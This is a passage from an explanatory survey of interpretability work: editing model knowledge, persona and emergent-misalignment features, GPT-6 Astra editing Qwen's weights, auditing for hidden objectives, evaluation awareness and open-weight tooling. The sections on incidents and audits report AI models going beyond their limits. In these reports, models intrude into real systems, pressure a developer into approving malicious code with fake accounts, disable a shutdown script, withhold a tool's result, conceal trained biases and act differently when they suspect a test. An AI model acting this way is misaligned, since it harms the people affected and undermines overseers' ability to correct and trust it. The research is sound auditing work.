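| (0.6, 0.8), related | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 2) | (0.3, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1), unrelated | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, −0.5) |

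MEMIT makes half the change, with half the damage. AlphaEdit makes the whole change without affecting the related key, but it damages the key (0, 1), which wasn't in the sample and which ROME would not have affected.

Real keys have thousands of numbers, so they leave much more room to avoid such collisions. But the sample contains 100,000 facts, more than the 14,336 numbers in each of Llama 3 8B's keys, so the facts together may use every direction at least slightly. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free if the preserved facts hardly use it, which makes the protection approximate.

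It still helped a great deal. These are the CounterFact scores for Llama 3 8B after 2,000 edits:

| | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT depends on the model. On GPT-J, MEMIT still scored 98.6% on the edited facts after 2,000 edits. Even AlphaEdit lowered Llama's score on similar subjects by more than 21 points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that preserved knowledge is safe. Its guarantee covers only the sampled facts, and a test can include others.

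Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran the original code and got nearly the same results as Fang and colleagues on three scores. They could not reproduce a fourth, which measures whether the model's longer answers fit the new facts. Fang and colleagues reported that this score rose from 24.1 to 32.4 on Llama 3, but Suresh and Hariharan found that it fell slightly, to 3.4, after editing. They don't know why the results differ. The discrepancy matters because the other three scores only compare the probabilities of two answers.

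Suresh and Hariharan also extended the editing to 10,000 facts. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, where the original tests stopped, and got worse after about 5,000. By then the models were also worse at general tasks and at refusing harmful requests. Results on newer models were uneven. Llama 3.2 1B learned 91.7% of the new facts, but its score on similar subjects fell from 85.1% to 60.0%. They attribute some of the unevenness to differences in architecture, since the code is written for a particular arrangement of layers and tokens.

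AlphaEdit therefore delays the damage from repeated editing but does not prevent it. It also does not address which layer to edit or how to update other facts that should change along with the edited one. Someone with thousands of facts to update is probably safer giving the model documents that contain the new facts.

### Realistic tests

Some high success rates come from a test that reveals part of the answer. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of the answer from the question and the correct tokens before it. Suppose the new answer is "New York City", but the model would have begun with "Boston". It gets the first token wrong, but is then given "New" to predict the second token and "New York" to predict the third. It could easily get two tokens out of three right for an answer it would never have given.

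*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every editing method did worse when the model wrote its own answer, and that the weaker methods lost the most, because one wrong token led to others. With realistic testing throughout, single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

Tests for side effects have a similar problem. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) scored an unedited Llama 3 8B for specificity, which is supposed to measure how well an edit leaves other facts unchanged. On about half of the test set, one scoring method gave 35.7% and another gave 97.6%. On the rest, they gave 0% and 81.2%. None of these differences can be side effects, since the model was unedited, so a specificity score means little without the same model's score before the edit.

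### Guiding training with a direction

To change a broad habit instead of a single fact, people usually fine-tune the model on examples. But fine-tuning can teach more than the examples were meant to. Two papers from 2025 use directions in the activations to control what the weights learn.

In *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others looked for directions for character traits, mainly evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Given a description of a trait, a language model wrote questions to ask, along with system prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. The researchers collected answers under both kinds of prompt and took the difference between the mean activations. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on various flawed datasets, some of which contained only mistakes in subjects like maths and medicine. The further fine-tuning moved a model along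 a trait's direction, the more strongly the model showed that trait, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97.

Their remedy, preventative steering, is to add the evil direction, w, to a model's activations during fine-tuning so that the model doesn't become evil. Suppose that fitting the training examples takes 3 more units of w. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights change to supply all 3. If the researchers add 3 units themselves, the weights don't need to supply any, and the model goes back to normal when the steering stops. If they add only 1, the weights still change to supply the other 2. This example is idealised, since training can also fit the examples in other ways. The method limited all three traits and lowered MMLU scores less than steering against the trait after training did.

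Helena Casademunt, Caden Juang and others did the opposite in a method called concept ablation fine-tuning. They remove the unwanted direction throughout training:

h′ = h − (h·w)w

Here w has length one. Anything the weights add along w at that point is removed before it can affect the answer, so training does not push them to add more. After training, the researchers stop removing the direction and use the model normally.

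The main test was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral Small 24B and compared their activations with those of the original models. They took candidate directions from either an SAE or the main directions in which the activations had changed. They then read text that activated each candidate, picked the directions that seemed related to misalignment, and fine-tuned again with those directions removed. Misaligned answers became about a tenth as common, and the models still learned to write insecure code.

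Both methods require someone to identify the unwanted trait before the final training run and to find a direction that correctly represents it. If the model can also represent the trait along another direction, it may learn the trait that way instead. Their advantage over editing a finished model is that the training examples still determine what the model learns about everything else.

### GPT-6 Astra's edit of Qwen

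In November 2026, an edit that one AI made to another became far better known than any of these. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model, better at maths without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the model's weights, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

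The edit worked mainly by making Qwen repeat itself less. In thinking mode, where Qwen reasons at length before answering, it tends to repeat itself until it runs out of space. This happened on 93% of problems before the edit and 33% after. Takehi and colleagues accept that the edit lets the model finish answers it could already work out. Astra had little success with Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops, and raised that model's score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

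Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains the edit from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a repetitive version of it. It took the difference of means as a direction for looping, u, then changed the second MLP matrix in layers 15 and 19. Each column w of such a matrix is the vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream, and Astra replaced it with

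w′ = w − 6(u·w)u

A column that used to add 0.1 of u now adds −0.5, so the neuron pushes the model away from looping whenever it would have pushed towards it. Astra did this to the 64 columns in each layer that wrote the most u on looping text. Each column has 1,024 numbers, so the edit changed 131,072 weights in total.

Most of the work was trial and error. On practice problems, removing the direction u from every column in the two layers raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, while removing a random direction gave 12.5%. The final version reached 55%. The work took 20.3 hours and 80 Python runs (Franzen, 2026, *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*). Barry then replaced the slowest part, choosing which columns to edit and by how much, with a standard optimisation that takes a few minutes. The resulting edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7%, compared with 50.9%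 for Astra's in the same test.

The claim that Astra can "natively" edit weights is therefore misleading. honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra read raw weights in some of the other experiments, but only in tiny networks. For Qwen, it wrote programs and ran the model on up to 50 batches of text. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that the result is a form of activation steering, since it pushes along one fixed direction by an amount that depends on the input. The formula supports this, but ROME fits the same description, and a steering vector built into the weights is still a lasting edit. Astra diagnosed the fault and carried out a sensible research project on its own.

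### How much did the edit improve Qwen?

The loops also stop when thinking mode is off, which is Qwen's default. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that a user who reran the tests this way got 44.0–51.7% from the unedited model, depending on how he counted answers. Another person found that, with thinking off, the edit lowered the model's MATH-500 score by 2.2 points. Takehi and colleagues correctly reply that changing the setting doesn't fix the weights, but most people who want correct answers would just change the setting.

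Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, supplied a comparison that the original study lacked, with edits found by ordinary training. He had Qwen solve practice problems with thinking off, kept its correct solutions and rewrote them as finished examples of thinking. He then trained only the weights with the largest gradients on these examples. This took a few minutes on one GPU:

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | Ran out of tokens | Measured by |
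|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, thinking on | 7.9% | 93.0% | Takehi and colleagues |
| Astra's edit, thinking on | 48.1% | 33.1% | Takehi and colleagues |
| Unedited, thinking off | 44.0–51.7% | 0.3% | User cited by Novaknown |
| Astra's edit, thinking on | 52.1% | 32.0% | Syed |
| Trained edit of 1,398 weights, thinking on | 45.7% | 11.5% | Syed |
| Astra's edit plus a larger trained edit at half strength, thinking on | 62.2% | 8.2% | Syed |

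All these runs had a limit of 32,768 tokens. With a limit of 4,096, the trained edit scored 39.5% and Astra's scored 6.7%, because Astra's version still produces long reasoning.

The two edits work in different parts of the model. Many of the weights in the trained edit multiply neuron-like values in the first three layers, and these values hardly vary between inputs. Qwen's layers have no constant terms, so changing these weights is a way to add one. For a version that trained only the weights attached to four such values, Syed got about the same accuracy by replacing the edit with three fixed steering vectors. These vectors are nearly perpendicular to Astra's looping direction.

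A behaviour, like a fact, can be changed somewhere other than where a researcher found it. Astra's edit stopped most of the loops, but that doesn't prove that u was their only cause, or even their main one.

Changing 0.016% of the weights is also a bigger edit than it sounds. When Syed trained 1,398 randomly chosen weights, the model scored only 16.3% with a 4,096-token limit. When he trained 139,750 random weights, roughly the size of Astra's edit, it scored 43.4%. With that many weights to train, it hardly mattered which ones he chose.

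The best argument for editing Qwen is the combined result of 62.2%, which is about ten points above the highest figure for the unedited model with thinking off. Repairing thinking mode therefore seems useful, but the two figures come from different people using different sampling settings, so a direct comparison would be better. It is also unknown how reliably Astra could repeat its part. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports only one attempt at each budget, and the attempt with 25 batches instead of 50 reached just 14.1%.

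### Tests for an edit

Before relying on an edit, a researcher should run five tests, each on the original model as well as the edited one:

| Test | How to run it |
|---|---|
| Success | Ask the model to write its own answer, with no part of the correct one supplied |
| Paraphrase | Reword the question, reverse it, and ask about things that follow from the new fact |
| Unrelated facts | Ask about similar subjects first, since their keys overlap most with the edited one |
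| General ability | Run standard benchmarks and refusal tests in the settings people will use, and repeat them as edits accumulate |
| Durability | Fine-tune the edited model on ordinary, unrelated data and repeat the other four tests |

Durability gets the least attention, and none of CounterFact's standard scores measures it. It matters most for edits meant to make a model safer, because anyone who has the weights can train them further and may undo the edit, intentionally or not. Saving the model can also undo part of an edit. Rounding Astra's edit to the 16-bit numbers in which Qwen stores its weights returned 884 of the 131,072 edited weights to their old values.

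## Using features to investigate a model's behaviour

To steer or edit a model, researchers need to know what to change. When a model behaves unexpectedly, they first have to find out why. They usually start with a transcript of the behaviour, look for features in the model that might explain it, and change the prompt or the activations to see whether the behaviour changes. Then they check the explanation against evidence from another source, such as the training data.

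### Why Claude answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in prose. They looked at five conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model wrote any of it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

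In the Russian case, the word "vodka" in the prompt probably didn't cause the Russian reply, because the descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". The model seemed to have inferred that the user's real first language was Russian. Training data could explain this if someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The researchers later found training examples of this kind.

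The replies alone showed that the model was choosing the wrong language, but not that it was guessing about the user. The explanation would have been in doubt if the descriptions had mentioned Spanish as often as Russian, or if no faulty examples had turned up. To prove the explanation, someone would have to retrain the model without the faulty examples.

A model's intentions are harder to establish. In the same audit, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's result, despite instructions to report results accurately. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception at the token where Claude gave the answer, but not before. The researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to hide it.

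They checked this with an attribution graph. Features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem, and its answer drew more on that early result than on the tool's output. This is good evidence of where the 491 came from. The conclusion about planning is weaker, because it depends on what the descriptions left out, and NLAs can miss things.

### Four teams and a planted motive

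It is hard to judge an investigation of a real model because nobody knows the right answer. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others at Anthropic therefore gave a model a hidden objective for other people to find.

Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during training. The study listed 52 things that reward models supposedly overrate, some harmless, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and others harmful, such as not advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why. The model also showed biases left out of this further training, so it had apparently learned to do whatever it believed a reward model would like.

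Four teams who knew nothing about this looked for worrying behaviour in the model and tried to find its cause. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and search its training data all found the cause. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it.

This doesn't show how much the weights helped, because the successful teams also had the training data. A team with the data but not the weights would have helped to separate the two effects. In later work at Anthropic, AI agents acting as the auditors could succeed with an SAE trained on text that included the made-up documents, but failed with one trained on text that did not. The SAE may therefore have worked largely as a complicated way of searching the training data.

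### The game without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in 2026 with tools trained only on general text. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original paper. To win, the agent had to establish in its report that the model had learned of its own habits as documented biases of reward models, rather than just list the habits.

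Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and ran the NLA over the reply. Some of the NLA's descriptions referred to known biases of reward models, most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea connecting the model's habits.

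An auditor can discover the chocolate habit just by asking for recipes, and NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of habits found. They did show the connection between a habit and its cause. Their descriptions would not have been evidence of that connection if an NLA built from an ordinary Haiku, which had never seen the documents, had produced the same ones.

Two details make the result less impressive. First, the researchers applied the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. At two-thirds of the way through, the usual place for an NLA, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone investigating a real model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Second, the NLA began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its descriptions may have drawn on information it had learned about the fictional study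 as well as on the activations. An auditor may not mind, since that information still came from the model under investigation.

Searching the right data also worked better than reading activations. Agents with only the text from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. An NLA did not help them further. Agents with all the training data did worse because they assumed the problem came from a later stage and mostly searched there.

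### Tests that the model recognises

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness while the model ran, and the rate rose to about 8%. Directions from SAEs worked no better than this simple steering.

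Someone reading only the answers would have seen a perfect score. The explanation would have failed if the score had stayed perfect under steering, or if steering along random directions of the same size had lowered it as much. The 8% figure isn't an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in normal use. It could be too low because steering removed only part of the awareness, or too high because steering can also damage a model's judgement.

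Models sometimes write that they think they are being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know how often Opus 4.6 suspects this without writing it. They took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each conversation, generated an NLA description for each token, and had another model judge whether any showed awareness of a test. Its judgements matched the researchers' on 97% of 186 descriptions they graded by hand.

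| Conversations | Share with signs of test awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems | 26% |
| A test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Claude Code sessions inside Anthropic | 4% |
| Ordinary chats on Claude's website | under 1% |

Claude never mentioned suspecting that it was being tested in the destructive-actions test. The 4% for Claude Code was two of 50 sessions, both about designing evaluations. The share was above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test.

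These figures depend on how many tokens are sampled. If each description independently had a 0.6% chance of showing awareness, then with 50 tokens sampled, 26% of conversations (1 − 0.994⁵⁰) would have at least one that did. With 100 tokens, 45% would. So the comparison with ordinary chats is more informative than the 26% itself, which doesn't mean that the model was 26% sure, or that it was aware of the test on only 26% of problems.

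It is also unclear what counts as awareness. Some descriptions named SWE-bench, but a model could recognise a famous set of problems from its training without concluding that it is being tested now. To check that the measure tracks belief, the researchers steered the model on six evaluations. Steering towards evaluation awareness increased the signs of it every time, and steering away reduced them. This is limited evidence because the added direction came from prompts about testing, and an NLA could report that content in the activations even if it had not changed what the model believed.

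Rewriting the prompts is a better test because it does not edit the activations. For example, the researchers turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. An increase in signs of awareness would have counted against the measure, but in all eleven rewritten evaluations these signs fell or stayed the same. Several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

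In one test, however, where Claude had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, it wrote down its suspicions of being tested more often than the NLA detected them. The suspicious passage was usually a small part of a long reply, so it could easily fall outside the 50 tokens. Even the descriptions of tokens right beside the passage didn't mention a test. The lack of references to deception in the arithmetic case is therefore weak evidence.

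If researchers ask a model afterwards whether a conversation was a test, its answer may not show whether it suspected this at the time. The question might prompt the model to notice clues it had missed earlier, and a deceptive model might lie.

### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

A model trained on insecure code can start giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects, which is an example of emergent misalignment. Researchers know which training caused the problem, but not why it had this effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and others at OpenAI, looks for the reason.

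Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on various kinds of bad code and bad advice, then used an SAE with 2.1 million features to compare its activations before and after. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most and steered with each of them. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment activates in ordinary text on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the toxic persona feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down made the fine-tuned models give fewer. Several other features that affected misalignment were about sarcasm and satire.

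This suggests that the model learned about nasty characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice made it act like one. Some reasoning models that OpenAI trained to give wrong answers wrote about taking on a "bad boy persona", which supports the explanation without relying on the SAE. Ordinary GPT-4o doesn't write out its reasoning, so its answers would have shown the misbehaviour but not this clue to its cause.

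The feature also gave an earlier warning than testing the model did. It became more active when as little as 5% of the training data was wrong, while the model's answers to the standard test questions still showed no misalignment.

The experiments show that the feature affects misaligned behaviour. The account would have failed if turning up the feature had only made GPT-4o quote villains. But "persona" is still an interpretation, because the feature could represent malicious content more generally, whoever is speaking. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's behaviour, so the remedy didn't require the feature.

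A study of individual neurons, rather than features, reached compatible conclusions. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in open-weight models before and after fine-tuning, including models with emergent misalignment. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. The changed neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in the fine-tuned models.

### An attack on a real developer

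Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in transcripts that this search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from a wider selection and found nothing else as serious.

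That part of the work needed only text, but the causes are harder to establish. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The claim of motivated reasoning concerns how a model reached a conclusion, so the model's activations could provide evidence for or against it.

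A separate incident shows how hard it is to settle such a question. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on and the usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

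One innocent explanation is that the model thought everyone it dealt with was part of the exercise. AISI tested this by replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this didn't reduce the attacks. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. The experiment used only inputs and outputs, yet it made the innocent explanation much less likely, though the model may not have believed what it was told.

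Newer Claude models attacked less and more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because the newer models were trained better or only because they recognised the test. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) lists this incident among the investigations his team at Anthropic has invested in significantly, but evidence from inside the model evidently did not lead the two organisations to agree.

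The Sonnet 4.5 experiment suggests a way to test whether attacks are rare in a newer model because of better training or because the model recognises the test. Researchers could suppress the model's evaluation awareness and replay the scenario, with random directions as a control. Better training would be the more likely explanation if attacks stayed rare, and recognising the test would be more likely if they returned to something like Mythos 5's rate. This would take many runs, because a small sample leaves the rate uncertain. Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

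### Why two leading teams changed course

Interpretability research now focuses more on investigations like these than on trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced this shift in its own work on 1 December 2025, and Anthropic's team announced a similar one on 3 December 2026.

DeepMind's team said it changed its approach because rapid progress in AI had brought new opportunities and problems, and because the field's own record was mixed. Partial understanding of models had proved useful, but complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach. One of the team's examples was its work on SAEs. It had spent much of 2024 trying to get better reconstructions from fewer features, but later decided that it had learned little from this about what SAEs were good for, and much more from trying them on practical tasks. The team now thinks the strongest argument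 for the new approach is that it seems likely to have more impact. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, used the Sonnet 4.5 case as an example because a simple method had solved a problem that mattered for a new model.

Sometimes the simplest way to investigate a model's behaviour is to read its written reasoning and change the prompt, without examining its activations. DeepMind's researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down partway through. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down came first. When the researchers said in the prompt that shutting down took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to look for a self-preservation feature.

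That approach depends on the model writing down the reasoning that matters, and Anthropic's change was partly a response to signs that models do this less. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The recent incidents are another reason for the change, because explaining them often requires knowing what the model was representing when it acted. Lindsey's team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

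### The case for full reverse-engineering

The original aim of reverse-engineering models was more ambitious than explaining incidents after they happen. testingthewaters points out that Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2021 that it might help people anticipate safety problems in powerful models that nobody had built yet. An investigation that begins with a worrying transcript can't do this, because the behaviour has already occurred.

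The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to how the newer approach measures success. It argues that interpretability takes extra work, and that if researchers judge it against easier black-box methods on immediate tasks, the projects that continue will be those that perform best on the tasks, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The post gives NLAs as an example of a tool that neither performs well on such tasks nor helps people understand the model.

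A commenter on DeepMind's announcement argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be useful, and would have done worse if they had chosen only projects likely to prove useful within ten years. DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, but its members disagree about how much of it to do. They want some researchers to continue with it, but think too many already prefer it because it is more satisfying. They suggest that researchers review exploratory work after about two weeks and continue only if they deliberately choose to. Two weeks might be too short for reverse-engineering a model, although the team allows more time for research that inherently takes longer.

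How much effort full reverse-engineering deserves also depends on whether it can succeed. Cammarata argues that most neurons are already readable, which makes full reverse-engineering look more feasible than it did in 2025, but his critics doubt that readable neurons bring it much closer.

The auditing game gives a more practical reason to keep trying. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and an agent that would detect one 15% of the time finds nothing. Even if the agent never raises false alarms, the chance falls only to about 46% (0.425/0.925). If 20 such agents found nothing and their failures were independent, it would fall to about 4%. But the failures probably aren't independent, since the agents would all use the same NLA at the same layer. A much fuller account of how the model works could give better grounds for ruling out a hidden motive,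 but nobody yet has one for any model in wide use.

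## What can be inspected and changed when the weights are public

Anthropic and OpenAI ran most of these investigations on their own models, whose weights they have not released. Anyone can use the same methods on an open-weight model after downloading it. How much they can find and change depends mostly on their hardware and skill, and on what the developer has published besides the weights.

### What each operation takes

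A weight usually takes up two bytes, so a model with 8 billion of them needs 16 GB of memory just to load. (Formats with fewer bits need less, at some cost in accuracy.)

| Model | Memory for the weights | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1.6 GB | A laptop |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 GB | One 24 GB graphics card |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54 GB | One 80 GB data-centre GPU |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 140 GB | Two 80 GB GPUs |
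| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | At least eleven 80 GB GPUs |

Recording activations takes little more than running the model, with a few lines of Python to copy them out at a chosen layer. Disk space is often a tighter limit than computation. Llama 3.1 8B computes a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer, or about 8 KB. Someone fitting a probe might save one vector for each of 1,000 passages, which takes 8 MB. Saving a vector for every token in a 100-million-token collection at one layer takes about 800 GB.

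Ablation and steering run on the same hardware. In one example from *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), three lines of code set three neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B to 10, and the model then completes "The truth is the" with a word like "lie" instead of "truth". Activation patching on 32 prompts took about a third of a second with the same model on a data-centre machine. The programming is easy for anyone who knows some Python, and most of the skill is needed to judge whether the result means anything.

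Downloading an SAE is much easier than training one, which takes more skill and about 12 hours on one GPU even for the small Gemma 2 2B. Google's instructions for *Gemma Scope 2* use SAELens, a free library that loads an SAE in a few lines of code. An SAE with 128,000 features for Llama 3.1 8B adds roughly a billion numbers, or 2 GB.

A ROME edit changes a single matrix and needs somewhat more memory than running the model, because it computes gradients. Fine-tuning every weight needs far more. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per weight for the gradients and the optimiser's running averages, or 128 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model. LoRA trains far fewer weights, so it can fit on one GPU.

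To publish an edited model, a person only has to upload it to a site such as Hugging Face, subject to the original model's licence. Other people can then run it without knowing how it was made.

### Three billion activations overnight

The largest open models are much harder to work with. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, published by Goodfire in February 2026, explains how the company's engineers collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with a trillion parameters. The model's developer, Moonshot, publishes it in a compressed format, but the engineers still had to split each copy across eight GPUs.

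The engineers wanted activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens, about half as much text as English Wikipedia. At 100 tokens a second, this would take nearly a year. They modified SGLang, a program for running models at high speed for many users, and reached 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines finished in six hours. That is 480 GPU-hours, or about $1,400 if a GPU costs $3 an hour to rent. The compressed activations took up 33 TB.

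Much of the difficulty was in keeping track of which token each activation came from, because SGLang joins pieces of unrelated documents and splits long ones to keep the GPUs busy. The engineers also had to copy the activations off the GPUs without pausing the model. They saved time by running the model on existing text, which it can process many tokens at a time, instead of generating new text one token at a time.

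They then trained an SAE on the activations and steered Kimi while it was reasoning. The post is good evidence that these methods can run on a model this large, but it gives examples without success rates, so it is weak evidence of how well they work at that size.

A university group could probably afford the computing, but it might not have anyone who can rewrite a program like SGLang. Free software is starting to help. In August 2026 Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, released interp-engine, which can read and change activations at 34 standard points in a model. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) reports over 40 times the throughput of the usual library on the large model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The gain was about sevenfold in a demonstration using the Jacobian lens.

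### Ready-made SAEs

Most people don't need to train an SAE, because three large collections are free to download. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's collection. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one that the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released in May 2026. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) presents one made mainly at Fudan University for a model from Meta.

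| Collection | Models covered | Places covered | Features per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 from 270M to 27B, base and chat versions | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs at every layer | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models from 1.7B to 35B | Residual stream at every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B, base version | Every layer and sublayer | 32,000 or 128,000 |

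A base model has learned only to continue text, and its developer trains it further to make a chat model. Llama Scope covers base models, as does Qwen-Scope with one exception. Someone studying how a chatbot refuses requests is therefore better off with Gemma Scope 2, for which McDougall and colleagues trained the base model's SAEs further on the chat model's answers.

For steering or finding features linked to a behaviour, Google DeepMind recommends residual-stream SAEs with 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active per token. For attribution graphs, it recommends transcoders, possibly with only 16,000 features because larger ones make the graphs take a lot of computation. The collection has cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. It also includes SAEs trained with different random seeds at four layers of each model, so users can check whether a feature reappears,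 which they couldn't do with the original Gemma Scope.

Few outsiders could have made such a collection. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data while making it, according to its announcement *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). That is over 3,000 times as much as Goodfire stored for one layer of Kimi.

### Keeping Chinese out of the answers

One of several worked applications in Qwen-Scope deals with a fault similar to Claude's unexpected Russian. Language models occasionally switch into Chinese partway through an answer in another language. Deng and colleagues looked for features that are much more active on Chinese text than on other languages. The encoder's value for the Chinese feature, measured before the SAE sets weak values to zero, rose over the tokens leading up to a switch. Subtracting the feature's direction just before the switch made switching less common, while subtracting the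 direction for an irrelevant language had almost no effect.

They then fine-tuned models with an extra term in the loss. For each Chinese feature and each token of text in another language, it adds

λ × max(0, reading − usual reading)

where the usual reading is the feature's average for that language. Suppose that the average on French text is −2, and on one token the reading rises to −0.5. The feature is still off, but the loss goes up by 1.5λ, so training discourages the rise before it leads to a switch. A threshold of zero would have missed it.

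These are the shares of answers containing unwanted Chinese after training on the larger of two datasets:

| Training method | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.81% | 0.96% |
| Best alternative tested | 0.53% | 0.70% |
| Fine-tuning with the feature term | 0.22% | 0.66% |

The method removed nearly three quarters of the switches in the small model but less than a third in the larger one, where it barely beat the alternatives. Deng and colleagues' claim that it preserved the models' general abilities is slightly overstated. In a test with the smaller dataset, the 8B model's MMLU score fell from 52.2% to 50.1%, although its score on a coding benchmark rose from 95.9% to 98.3%.

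The finished model runs without the SAE, but the repair depends on finding a feature the model doesn't need. Deng and colleagues also found features for endless repetition, but these were active even when a model was appropriately repeating a user's question, so the researchers didn't suppress them in the same way.

### Browsers and borrowed computers

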